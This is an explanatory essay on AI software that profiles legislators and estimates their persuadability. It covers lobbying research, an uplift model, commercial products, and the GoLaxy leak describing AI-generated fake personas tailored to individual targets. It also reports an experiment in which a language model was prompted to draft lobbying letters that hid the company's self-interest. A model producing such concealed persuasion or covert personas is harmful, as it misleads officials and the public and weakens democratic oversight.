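# AI tools that identify persuadable policymakers, and their risks for democratic oversight

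## Lobbying, access and persuadability

Lobbying means contacting public officials or their staff, directly or through others, to influence a public decision. Anyone can do it, including a school class or a drug company. Much of the work happens before any contact, because a lobbyist has to choose which of several hundred officials to approach, in what order and with which arguments. Lobbyists have usually made these choices from experience and personal acquaintance. AI systems can now do part of this work by compiling files on officials, predicting their votes and drafting a separate message for each. These tools may give more influence to those who can already afford a lot of lobbying, and may make that influence harder for the public to see. How serious these risks are depends on what lobbyists do and what officials need from them. Most of the research on these questions concerns the United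 States Congress.

### Who lobbies whom

Researchers usually distinguish inside lobbying, or talking to policymakers directly, from outside lobbying, or trying to shift public opinion to put pressure on them. *Informational Lobbying* (Matt_Lerner, 2020) reviews the evidence on inside lobbying, which includes most efforts to choose individual officials to approach.

US law defines a lobbyist more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. This summary comes from *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits compliance with the act for Congress every year. Some lobbyists are employees of the company, union or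 charity they speak for. Others work for commercial firms with many clients, and these hired lobbyists were already the majority of registered lobbyists when Groll and McKinley wrote *Modern Lobbying* (2015).

Most federal lobbying money comes from business. Total spending reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's annual report on the top lobbying firms. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reviews research in which corporations and trade associations accounted for more than 84 percent of federal spending, and issue and ideological membership groups for 2 percent. Those shares are about twenty years old. The imbalance is also smaller when measured by number of groups instead of dollars. Across 98 issues before Congress around 2000, business and professional groups made up 54 percent of the organisations lobbying.

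Lobbyists' targets include members of Congress, their paid staff and senior agency officials. From a random sample of quarterly disclosure reports, GAO estimated that 86 percent listed lobbying of the House of Representatives, 83 percent listed the Senate and about half listed a federal agency. Aides read proposals and brief the member, so half an hour with a senior aide can be as useful to a lobbyist as half an hour with the member. Agency officials write and enforce the detailed rules that a statute leaves open, and sometimes one official can settle a question alone.

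In Congress, lobbyists concentrate on people with power over the agenda. De Figueiredo and Richter found broad agreement that the most likely targets are bill sponsors, party leaders, and members of committees that handle the issue or the budget, especially the chairs. Parrott (2019) notes in *What Role Do Interest Groups Play in House Committees?* that scholars increasingly treat committees as crucial to explaining how interest groups gain influence in Congress. Lobbyists also approach allies and members who are close to undecided, and mostly leave staunch opponents alone.

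### What lobbyists offer, and why officials accept it

Campaign money plays a part in lobbying, but most of what lobbyists give a congressional office is help with its work. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) lists three kinds: policy information (what a bill would do), political intelligence (who else supports it, and what voters at home think) and labour. Groll and McKinley describe the labour, drawing on an eleven-month field study of federal lobbyists. Lobbyists write policy reports, draft statutory language, and visit other offices to recruit co-sponsors or line up votes against a bill. They give staffers career advice and tell them which offices are hiring. They also raise campaign contributions. A member who accepts one inside a congressional office risks a fine and up to three years in prison, so each party keeps a club just off the Capitol grounds where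 members can meet donors over a meal.

Officials accept the help because they are short of time. *Members of Congress Are Working Hard, but Are They Accomplishing Much?* (Fitch, 2013) reported a survey in which members worked about 70 hours a week when Congress was in session. In 2017, only 6 percent of senior staff were "very satisfied" that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on legislation, according to the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) also found that many senior aides showed signs that may lead to burnout.

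*Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, by Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, builds a theory on this shortage. In its model, an interest group wants a favour, and the politician does not know whether granting it would serve her own political or ideological goals. She can investigate, but that takes time. She can instead rely on a lobbyist who already knows the answer, provided that the lobbyist sometimes turns clients away, since one who vouched for everyone would soon lose credibility. The paper tests this using the records that lobbyists for foreign clients must file, which list individual contacts. Lobbyists were more likely to have contact with politicians who shared their ideology, but among the politicians they had contact with, they brought fewer clients to those whose ideology was closer to their own. This fits the theory that lobbyists protect their standing with the politicians who trust them.

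Lobbyists' clients largely buy access, meaning an official or senior aide's time and attention for their case. Access depends heavily on who is asking. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) found that when politicians move to a new committee, the lobbyists who know them tend to switch issues to follow them. A study described by de Figueiredo and Richter found that lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose about 23 percent of their revenue when that senator leaves office. LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 percent more than the year before.

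### What persuadability is

Access gives lobbyists a chance to make their case, but whether that changes anything depends on the official's persuadability. Persuadability is how much an official's chance of supporting a measure would change if someone approached them in a given way, and it is measured as uplift.

uplift = chance of support if contacted − chance of support if not contacted

If a member has a 30 percent chance of backing a bill when left alone and a 45 percent chance after a visit from the bill's advocates, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can also be zero or negative. It is negative, for example, when a clumsy approach annoys a member who was leaning in favour. Any figure for uplift is an estimate, because nobody can observe the same member both contacted and left alone at once.

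Persuadability is how much lobbying would change an official's chance of supporting a bill, a change called uplift. People often use "persuadable" to mean moderate or undecided, but officials in either group can be hard to persuade. A centrist may be immovable on a bill that would close the one factory her district depends on. An undecided member may have about a 50 percent chance of supporting a bill, and a lobbyist's visit won't change that if she is waiting to hear from her party's leaders. A member whose chance of support rises from 5 percent to 25 percent after a good meeting has high uplift, though he will probably still vote no. Correctly predicting an official's vote therefore reveals the official's position before any lobbying, but gives no direct information about persuadability.

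Accessibility and power are both different from persuadability. Some offices will meet with almost anyone who brings a constituent, listen politely, and then do what they had already planned. A party leader may be able to kill a bill but be unmoved by arguments about it.

Persuadability also depends on what counts as support. Lobbying a firm ally has almost no uplift on her vote, which was never in doubt. But voting takes less effort than other kinds of support, and the same ally may have no plans to sponsor the bill, offer an amendment or spend an afternoon persuading colleagues. A lobbyist may have a large effect on whether she does these things. Earlier studies had found that contributions had little effect on floor votes, but Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, argued that money affects this kind of participation. Using data from three House committees, they found a link between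 contributions and how actively members took part. Hall and Deardorff go further and treat most lobbying as a subsidy to allies who already agree. A claim that an official is persuadable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the act, the messenger and the approach.

### The value of a contact

Uplift alone does not tell a lobbyist whom to call. A simple model adds the two other things that matter:

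value of a contact = chance of being heard × uplift if heard × chance that this official decides the outcome

The last term is the chance that the official is pivotal, meaning that their vote or decision could change the outcome. The terms multiply because a contact helps only if the official hears the case, the hearing produces support that would not otherwise have come, and that support decides the outcome. The product is the increase in the measure's overall chance of success, assuming that a contact has no effect if the official doesn't listen and that whether the official is pivotal is independent of whether the contact works.

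Take a client who wants a bill passed, and three invented officials.

The first policymaker is a party leader who opposes the bill. He rarely sees its advocates, and a meeting would raise the chance that he lets the bill through only from 3 to 5 percent, but there is a 50 percent chance that his decision determines the bill's fate. The second is an undecided member with no leadership post. She is fairly easy to meet, and a good meeting would raise the chance that she votes for the bill from 50 to 70 percent, but there is only a 2 percent chance that her vote decides the outcome. The third is a committee chair who likes the bill and would vote for it without being lobbied. The committee's calendar is crowded, and a meeting would raise the chance that the chair finds room for the bill this session from 60 to 65 percent.

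| Official | Chance of being heard | Uplift if heard | Chance of deciding the outcome | Rise in the bill's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful opponent | 10% | 2 points | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Undecided backbencher | 60% | 20 points | 2% | 0.24 points |
| Friendly chair | 90% | 5 points | 40% | 1.8 points |

The backbencher is by far the most persuadable of the three, with four times the chair's uplift, but contacting the chair is worth seven and a half times as much. If the bill is worth $10 million to the client, calling the chair is worth $180,000, calling the backbencher $24,000 and calling the opponent $10,000, before subtracting the cost of each call.

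The order changes if the floor vote tightens enough. The backbencher becomes the best target once her chance of casting the deciding vote passes 15 percent, and at 20 percent a contact with her is worth 2.4 points. A contact with the opponent would be worth only 1 point even if his uplift matched the backbencher's 20 points, because he so seldom listens.

University lobbying is a case in which legislators' power probably made the difference. A study that de Figueiredo and Richter describe compared what universities spent on lobbying with the earmarks they received between 1997 and 1999. Earmarks are grants that Congress sets aside for particular institutions. Universities that expect to win earmarks may lobby more, so the study used overhead rates to separate cause from effect. These rates are the extra charge for running costs that a university negotiates with federal agencies on its research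 grants. The study argued that they affect lobbying spending but have no direct effect on earmarks. Lobbying increased earmarks where the university's local member sat on an appropriations committee, which controls spending, but had no statistically significant effect elsewhere. Nearly every member would presumably like to bring money home to a local university, so the likeliest explanation is that only some could deliver it. However, appropriators might also have been easier to reach or persuade, and the study does not rule this out.

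The model treats each contact as separate, but a friendly chair may go on to persuade the backbencher. It also treats the chance of being heard as a fixed trait of the official, but that chance depends on the lobbyist too and can fall with repeated contact. The lobbyists in Groll and McKinley's account worried about calling an office too often, and would schedule a formal meeting only if they had a specific request that the office might reasonably grant.

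Still, the model is close to how lobbyists already plan. Groll and McKinley describe strategy sessions built around a spreadsheet of names, typically the possible co-sponsors who would make up a majority. The lobbyists then work out which of them already knows each person on the list. This roughly covers power and access, but the account doesn't include a separate estimate of persuadability, which a new prediction tool would most need to supply.

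### Democratic oversight

Democratic oversight means that legislators and regulators supervise powerful actors, including large companies and the government's own agencies, and that the public can see who influences those legislators and regulators.

Lobbying can help legislators supervise agencies. *Lobbying for the Public Interest* (Hall and Miler, 2001) starts from the problem that elected officials hand decisions to agencies and then have to keep those agencies responsive. In a later version of the paper, Hall and Miler add that challenging an agency demands a lot of legislators, who have little capacity and weak incentives to do it. They argue that lobbyists make up some of the shortfall. An environmental group that gives a busy member a finished brief on an agency's failings makes it more likely that someone will ask the agency about them. A chemical company can use the same method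 to get the agency to back off. When an industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

The public relies largely on disclosure to oversee lobbying. Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 after questions about lobbyists' influence led to calls for more openness. The quarterly reports name the client, the lobbyists, the general issues, the sums involved, and the chambers and agencies contacted. De Figueiredo and Richter note that the reports do not have to name the legislators whom the lobbyists targeted. A report could therefore show that a firm lobbied the House on trade without revealing that it had singled out one committee chair to persuade.

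That gap matters because the model measures only a contact's value to the client. If the friendly chair heads the committee that supervises the client's industry, the call is still worth 1.8 points, regardless of whether the bill closes or opens a safety loophole and whether anyone outside the office learns of the call.

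## Tools that already profile officials

The lobbyists in Groll and McKinley's field study planned from a spreadsheet of names and worked out among themselves who knew each person on it. Several companies now sell software that fills in much of that spreadsheet. It collects records on officials, infers their positions and whom they know, helps pick out the ones to approach, and drafts messages. The main source on these products is the companies' own websites, which mix plain description with advertising. A buyer can check whether a directory lists 12,500 congressional staff, but it is much harder to check whether using it wins votes, and the companies cite no tests showing that it does.

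### Collecting records

Tools that profile officials start with the public record. Legisletter's *AI-Powered Government Relations Intelligence* advertises files on all 535 members of Congress, covering their votes, sponsored and co-sponsored bills, committee seats, policy priorities and social media accounts. It also lists names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers for congressional staff. These contacts may be more useful than the member files, since a lobbyist working on drug prices needs to reach the aide who handles health policy. The product also shows which organisations are already lobbying on a bill and how much they are spending.

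Much of the data describes the district instead of the member. Users can filter legislators by more than 50 district characteristics, including median income, the share of residents without health insurance, main sources of employment and the margin at the last election. A company about to lose an energy tax credit could use these filters to find the members whose constituents stand to lose the most jobs.

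Plural Policy, which makes software for following state and federal legislation, publishes a checklist of what lobbyists should know about each legislator. It includes donations from relevant industries, votes on related issues over the current session and the previous two, and bills that the legislator introduced but that died in committee, because these often come back. Plural Policy points out that anyone could always have compiled this information, but that doing so took so much time and money that mostly the best-connected and best-funded lobbyists had it. State legislatures together introduce more than 200,000 bills per session, by the company's count, which is more than any team of people can follow. At this stage, software mainly makes the same research faster and cheaper.

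Data brokers also sell personal information from commercial, government and other public sources, typically without people's knowledge (Joint Economic Committee Minority, 2026). They can use machine learning to join scattered fragments into one profile, according to Bowman and Dwyer's (2026) slides for a meeting of California's privacy agency. For example, a broker might connect a phone's identification number to a home address.

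Data brokers' databases include officials, like everyone else. A Senate hearing on data brokers followed the 2025 attacks that killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband. According to Biometric Update's *There’s a national reckoning in the US on data brokers*, investigators found that the alleged killer had compiled detailed dossiers from data brokers and people-search websites. The case didn't involve lobbying, but it shows how much someone with no special access can learn about a legislator. A lobbyist could add the same kind of material to a profile, though privacy law may restrict this. The makers of lobbying software don't advertise using such data. Legisletter and Plural Policy list records of officials' public work and their districts, and Premonition's *Data-Driven Lobbying*, which promotes a tool for judging lobbyists, describes its sources as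 public.

### Inferring positions and relationships

Past votes are a poor guide to a new issue, so some products also search what officials have said. Quorum says its platform combines legislative tracking with tools for organising supporters and managing political action committees, the funds through which organisations give campaign money. The platform includes an AI assistant called Quincy. Quorum's *5 Tips for Targeting Lawmakers to Get Your Bill Passed* (2026) describes Quincy processing floor speeches, social media posts and committee transcripts to identify a lawmaker's current stance. If a senator has never voted on a privacy bill but complained about data brokers at a hearing three years ago, this kind of search can find the remark in seconds, while a busy lobbyist would probably miss it.

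The company says this is faster than manual tracking, which seems likely, but it does not report how often the inferred stance is correct. Members sometimes praise a bill and then vote with their party against it. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately software can predict votes.

Premonition's software maps connections between lawmakers, lobbyists and outcomes, and calculates each lobbyist's "win rate" by committee, agency, issue and party. The customers are companies deciding which lobbyist to hire, so the product profiles lobbyists at least as much as officials. A raw win rate can't show who gets results, although Premonition presents it as a measure of that. A lobbyist who works only on popular bills with an 80 percent chance of passing will win about 80 percent of the time, even without making a difference to any of them. Another who takes on nearly hopeless bills and raises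 their chances from 5 to 15 percent will win only about 15 percent of the time, but is the only one of the two worth paying. To tell them apart, Premonition would have to estimate how each bill would have done without the lobbyist. The company doesn't explain whether it tries to.

### Choosing whom to approach

Quorum recommends thanking legislators who support a campaign's position and sending the rest a message meant to change their minds, an approach known in the trade as "thank and spank." The company says legislators would ideally be sorted by their anticipated votes, but these are not always public, so campaigns may have to go by party or chamber. Quincy refines the list by checking who has sponsored the bill and what members have said about it. This helps a campaign focus on "swing" lawmakers and avoid flooding a member's office with emails condemning a bill the member has co-sponsored,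 which the company warns would damage the campaign's credibility. For a committee, Quorum advises choosing a few targets, such as the leaders and swing members, rather than sending a diluted message to all 25.

Legisletter also scores each district by how much a bill would affect it, based on economics, demographics and policy relevance, and identifies swing votes by electoral margin. In one of the company's scenarios, a surprise amendment threatens a technology firm 72 hours before a committee vote. The firm's lobbyists look up the committee's members and the sponsor's voting history, pick out the members with narrow margins, and ask the firm's employees to write to the committee.

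All of these signals tell a lobbyist something, but they bear on different parts of the value of a contact.

| Signal | Products that use it | What it mainly indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Past votes, sponsorships, public statements | Quorum, Legisletter, Plural Policy | The official's position |
| Committee seat or chair | Quorum, Legisletter, Plural Policy | The chance that the official decides the outcome |
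| Past links with particular lobbyists | Premonition | The chance that the official will hear the case |
| Electoral margin, effect on the district | Legisletter, Plural Policy | Pressure from voters |

None of these companies describes estimating persuadability. They call lawmakers "swing" if their record is mixed or their seat is at risk, but neither fact shows that a visit or a letter would change what the lawmaker does. Electoral margin is the closest indicator of persuadability, because a member who won by one point has good reason to care what constituents write. But that member may also be bound by a promise to voters, while a colleague in a safe seat is free to listen. To measure uplift, a company would need to compare officials whom lobbyists contacted with similar officials whom they didn't. The products instead sort officials by their characteristics and records, much as an experienced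 lobbyist would, but faster and for every legislator in the country.

### From drafting letters to preparing meetings

Researchers were testing language models on lobbying work soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its business from its annual financial filing. Nay prompted the model to classify the bill as potentially relevant to the company or not, explain its answer and rate its confidence.

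The language model text-davinci-003 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1 percent of 485 pairs of bills and companies. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9 percent, or about 20 fewer correct pairs. The model's predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2 percent. John Nay, who ran the test, saw the improvement between versions as a sign that performance on lobbying tasks could keep improving quickly.

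When the model judged a bill relevant, it also wrote to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, was not much use as lobbying, because it praised a bill to make Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices, saying this would keep prices fair. Nay then told the model to remember that the company wanted to maximise profits and avoid restrictions on its products, and to propose profitable changes while attributing them to broader reasons. In the next letter, the model still supported the bill but asked Medicare to take account of what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing, without mentioning that this would help Alkermes.

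Nay's experiment involved no targeting. The letter always went to the bill's sponsor, and the model received no information about that person, so it could not tailor the letter to them. The experiment is now dated because the model is several generations old and companies sell both of the functions Nay tested.

Fed10, a startup whose three founders are undergraduates, matches bills to companies. The founders lobbied successfully for a Nevada bill before they were old enough to vote. According to YC Tier List, a website that rates young companies, Fed10 matches bills to clients by likely impact instead of by keyword. A search for "pharmacy" would miss a pharmacy rule hidden in a bill about roads. According to the same listing, Fed10 also looks for vehicle bills, which legislators use to carry unrelated provisions through at a late stage. A vehicle bill had once caught the founders by surprise.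 The listing is a thin source, and it describes a tool for finding threats in legislation, not for ranking officials.

Legisletter uses AI to run letter-writing campaigns. A lobbying firm pastes in a client's policy brief and selects the legislators to write to, and the software generates a campaign page with talking points. When supporters visit the page, AI writes a different letter for each of them based on their circumstances. In another of the company's scenarios, factory workers in Georgia write about jobs while suppliers in Ohio write about contracts. Legisletter says it varies the letters because congressional offices tally form letters and ignore them, and these will look like individual correspondence. The company verifies that each sender has a real address in the district. The page can carry the client's brand and web address, so supporters never see Legisletter's name.

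The letters vary with the sender and not with the official who receives them, so they are not quite tailored. The same argument about jobs may reach a sceptic and an ally. Quorum's customers can tailor messages a little more by having their supporters write differently to backers and opponents of a bill. They can also aim online advertisements at specific places. Quorum suggests the Rayburn building, where many House members have their offices, and the hotels and halls where lawmakers gather for conferences or retreats.

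Companies' claims about results are less well supported. Legisletter reports having delivered more than 280,000 letters and promises to answer clients' question "Did this work?", but it answers with a record of who wrote to whom. Its example, which it calls "proof of impact", is 847 verified constituents in 312 districts contacting their representatives about one bill. This proves that the messages were delivered, but the representatives might all have voted as they already intended.

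The newest products are agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Quorum sells agents that prepare talking points before a meeting and afterwards log what the lobbyist learned. Another function scans every bill and ranks them by relevance. Bloomberg Government's *AI for Government Relations* lists stakeholder research, regulatory monitoring and strategic briefings among the uses of its own tools. It also warns that general-purpose AI can create privacy, bias and accuracy problems. Bloomberg Government has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells the specialised alternative, but inaccurate output could still embarrass a lobbyist, for example by leading them to thank a senator for a vote that never happened.

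The companies say that people still choose which officials to approach and do the talking. Plural Policy says that "relationships still win" and that legislators take a lobbyist's call because of a track record built over years. The meeting log may be the most consequential change. If a firm's agents recorded every contact and what each official did next, the firm would begin to collect the data needed to estimate persuadability. The data would be hard to interpret, though, because lobbyists choose whom to meet.

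### A profiling tool inside Congress

A political office can now build its own profiling software instead of buying it. In November 2026, the Washington Sun found the source code of a program called Caucus Pulse in a public online repository. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had built it largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. The program used paid access to the social network X to collect posts from hundreds of accounts, most of them belonging to House members and journalists. It processed 114,647 posts in roughly six weeks, or about 2,700 a day. It tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries and logged which members defended him. It also drafted one-liners for him to use against Republicans.

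Caucus Pulse also produced political advice. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning about AI, its recommendations were that Jeffries pursue hearings and oversight of the technology instead of a bill, and that he avoid echoing the researcher's concerns because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office told reporters that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so there is no sign that it influenced a decision.

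Party leaders have always tracked their members' loyalties, and this use of AI is not lobbying. But the program drew on posts that anyone can buy, and one congressional employee could build it with a general-purpose model. A small lobbying firm or a foreign government could do the same without going to Quorum.

### The GoLaxy documents

According to leaked documents, a Chinese company has the largest known set of AI-assisted profiles of American politicians. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist who advises Vanderbilt University on national security, received a link to files in Mandarin. He took them to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical. The 399 pages appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that described itself in them as a private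 enterprise. Benson found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded the company and that it had nearly 1,000 employees. By his reading, the documents also showed ties to military and civilian intelligence and a stated aim of serving China's national security.

The files included profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and of over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*. The Record adds that the 117 members were all Republicans and that GoLaxy had also listed thousands of right-wing influencers. It gives little detail about what the profiles contained, but says screenshots showed names and photographs of well-known people. The documents also described a method for collecting millions of data points from social media, building psychological profiles from them,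 and using generative AI to create fake online personalities suited to each target. Those personalities would hold conversations and adapt to the replies. GoLaxy used AI tools including a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Goldstein compared this with his own work a decade earlier, when he grouped people by 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income, and considered that good enough. The documents described personas made for a single person.

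Lobbyists and GoLaxy might want much the same file on a member of Congress, but they would use it differently. A lobbyist normally has to name the client to the office before asking for anything, whereas a fake persona is useful only while the target doesn't know who is behind it. The persona could also bypass the member and try to persuade the influencers and voters the member listens to.

The published accounts don't show that GoLaxy used its profiles against Congress. The company allegedly deployed its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election, and against critics of the national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. The Record reports only that they were "possibly" used in the United States. No one has identified a member of Congress whom the personas contacted, or a vote they changed. GoLaxy might also have compiled files on famous Americans simply to show what it could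 do, in the hope of winning government contracts. Benson believes that Beijing had been saving American data from earlier thefts, including the 2015 breach of the federal personnel office, for a purpose like this. But he offers no evidence that stolen records went into the profiles, and the method in the documents relies on social media posts.

GoLaxy denied the claims when The New York Times asked about them before publishing an opinion article by the two researchers. Goldstein says that pages began to disappear from the company's website almost immediately, including a section on its relationships with government. The removals look suspicious, though a company facing a false story might also take down pages that seemed to support it. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Vanderbilt has since released them, and in *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson invite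 journalists and policymakers to examine the evidence. Outsiders can now check the researchers' reading of the files, but publication alone does not establish whether the files are genuine or whether GoLaxy's system worked as well as its staff wrote that it did.

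## Three views of what these tools do to lobbying power

There is little direct evidence of how profiling software affects the balance of power between lobbies, since the companies that sell it cite no tests of whether it wins votes. Predictions therefore depend on what people think makes lobbying work. Some expect AI targeting to concentrate power in organisations that are already powerful. Others expect it to spread power by giving small groups research that previously only large firms could afford. A third group expects little change because they think lobbying depends on trust and party loyalty, which software cannot supply.

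### AI targeting concentrates power

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early case for this view in *AI and Political Lobbying* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), an essay published weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The strongest version of the argument is as follows.

1. Successful lobbying takes the right message to the right official at the right time. Few people are good at arranging this, so they charge a lot.
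2. AI systems can learn much of the skill from public records and apply it faster, more cheaply and in many more legislatures at once.
3. Acting on the software's advice still takes money, and people whom officials will agree to meet. Wealthy organisations have more of both.
4. Better advice makes each meeting and each dollar achieve more.

Therefore, organisations with the most money and access gain the most from the tools, and lobbying power becomes more concentrated.

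Schneier and Sanders imagined software that could find "the weakest points in the policymaking system" and exploit them. It might target undecided members of the committee handling a bill, then switch to members of the majority party as a floor vote approached. It might identify members who influence party leaders but whom few lobbyists court because of their low profile. It could also influence a member indirectly, by finding the outside group that most affects her public positions and estimating how large a donation would win that group over.

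Schneier and Sanders worry most that software could accelerate lobbying, which it could do without outperforming a veteran lobbyist. Lobbying firms tend to work in a single state because each state has its own laws, procedures and political structure. Software that could handle those differences would let one firm work in all of them.

Premises 3 and 4 explain why cheap software might still favour the rich. Suppose a company can get 40 useful meetings about a bill, a charity on the other side can get four, and each meeting moves the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The company has an advantage of 18 points. If both sides then get the same software for free, and better targeting doubles the effect of every meeting, the company's advantage grows to 36 points. This assumes that the company's fortieth meeting is as useful as its first. If the company was already seeing everyone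 who mattered, the software would do little for it, and the charity might start to catch up.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on who can buy the software. In *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023), a follow-up published a month later, Schneier and Sanders predicted that AI lobbying tools would be available mainly to the richest people and groups. That prediction has held up poorly, given that a single congressional staffer could build Caucus Pulse with a general-purpose model. It was also hard to reconcile with their first essay, which said that anyone might get to use such software and called this the technology's biggest potential benefit. The first essay still expected powerful institutions to use it most successfully, because someone has to walk the halls of the legislature and supply the campaign money.

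### Small changes that nobody notices

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), Sanders and Schneier describe a way to gain influence that requires much less persuasion. They use political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways readers would not expect.

Lobbyists can hide who benefits from a bill without using AI. A 2013 Massachusetts bill would have restricted the commercial use of data from online services for schoolchildren. It appealed to people who cared about pupils' privacy. According to Sanders and Schneier, however, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

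Sanders and Schneier think that software could look for changes like this systematically, in three steps:

1. A language model trained on past amendments drafts a huge number of small changes to a bill, and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one really does.
2. A financial model estimates how much each change would be worth to the client.
3. A model of the relationships between legislators, lobbyists and outside groups works out how to get the most profitable changes into law. For example, it might estimate the chance that a campaign contribution of a given size would flip a member's vote.

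The last step is a form of targeting, and it is easier when the change is obscure. A lobbyist has to help assemble a majority to pass a controversial bill, but may need only one member to propose adding a sentence to a budget bill of several thousand pages, as long as nobody objects. Even members who notice the sentence may let it through because Congress has to pass the budget. The approach could also work well in state politics, where winning a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions and a single donor can have a lot of influence.

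Sanders and Schneier's main evidence is McKay's study of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. McKay examined 564 amendments considered by the Senate Finance Committee in 2009 and the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments went straight into amendments, and an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to particular senators on the committee. Sanders and Schneier infer that a computer model can predict which amendments will succeed and how lobbyists can best secure them. The study does suggest that outcomes follow a pattern, but groups may give to senators who would have backed them anyway. If so, a model could predict the result very well without helping a lobbyist change it.

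When The Washington Times (2023) covered the argument, its authors had not yet seen lobbying firms use such tools. Schneier expected them to appear first in tax and regulation, where changes can bring a client a windfall. Companies now sell software that finds relevant bills and drafts text, which covers parts of the first two steps. The descriptions of the products in the previous section include no method for estimating whether a contribution or a meeting would change a vote.

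### What Schneier and Sanders say now

Schneier and Sanders give more weight to the benefits in their later book, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), where they argue that AI could help citizens reach agreement and organise, as well as help powerful people gain more power. According to the review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), the book's chapter on negotiating legislation suggests that AI might advise lobbyists on where to send campaign donations, but might also give each legislator an assistant that helps her negotiate with many colleagues at once. The chapter still ends by warning that AI will tend to concentrate influence among a powerful elite "unless democracies take steps to inhibit that outcome."

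In Jacobsen's 2025 interview with both authors, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders explained why spreading power is harder. People in Massachusetts are trying out AI to help groups agree on policy proposals. Dubai's ruler has pledged that AI will help draw up a comprehensive legislative plan for the United Arab Emirates. Sanders said he can't use ChatGPT to do the same, however good the next version is.

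Legislators with few staff have long relied on lobbyists to draft bills, and the book suggests that AI could do some of that work with fewer obligations attached. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to help with a bill on water infrastructure, which became the first law known to have been written by AI. Schneier and Sanders say in Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, a summary of their book, that legislators increasingly find an AI tool as easy to use as a lobbyist. If so, lobbyists would do less of the free work that they now exchange for access. That would weaken rich and poor lobbies alike, though the rich ones presumably do more of this work.

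AI tools can help legislators' offices only if the offices adopt them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes lobbyists using an AI tool to digest the annual defence bill in a few clicks, while congressional staff search it by keyword. It warns that AI could leave Congress further behind outside interests, but says it could also help Congress catch up.

### AI targeting spreads power

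The opposing view starts from the same fall in costs. Its strongest version goes like this:

1. Small groups often fail because they don't know which officials to approach, when, or with what request. Many officials would be open to their case.
2. AI tools can supply this knowledge for little or no money.
3. Large firms already get it from experienced lobbyists, so the tools add less to what they have.
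4. Officials will listen to a small group that brings a useful request to the right office.

Therefore, small groups gain more than large ones, and lobbying power spreads.

Some people who hold this view have nothing to sell. Candace Moix and Julie Lin, who both went through TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, built a free platform called MyCapitol.ai. Moix got the idea from watching Senate staff deal with advocacy groups and industry lobbyists. The lobbyists had more effect on legislation and knew better how to reach the right people. The platform combines government data on bills, donors and lobbying, and uses Claude to summarise members' careers and draft letters and policy briefs. It is also meant to help users identify "the right champions" for a proposal.

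The Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform* welcomes the project as a way to reduce the disadvantage of groups with few resources. The article says that professional lobbyists and senior staff already know from years of experience what the tool is meant to infer, while everyone else has much to learn. That supports premise 3, but it doesn't show that a small group with the same information would get the same reception, and the article reports no legislative results.

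Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes a more theoretical argument that politics often ignores widely shared interests because organising the people who share them costs too much, so they never form a group. For example, a rule change might let a factory emit more pollution, earning its owner $300,000 and costing each of 10,000 nearby residents $50. The residents would lose $500,000 in total, but nobody would spend a week organising the neighbours to save $50. The owner could pay a lobbyist $50,000 and still gain $250,000. If AI agents could find all the residents and collect $5 from each, the residents could afford a lobbyist too.

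Krier mostly has private bargains in mind, such as a payment from the factory to its neighbours, so applying his argument to lobbying extends it. Even if organising becomes easier, each resident would still do better by keeping the $5 and letting the others pay. Krier wrote in a personal capacity, but he leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, so he has a stake in the subject.

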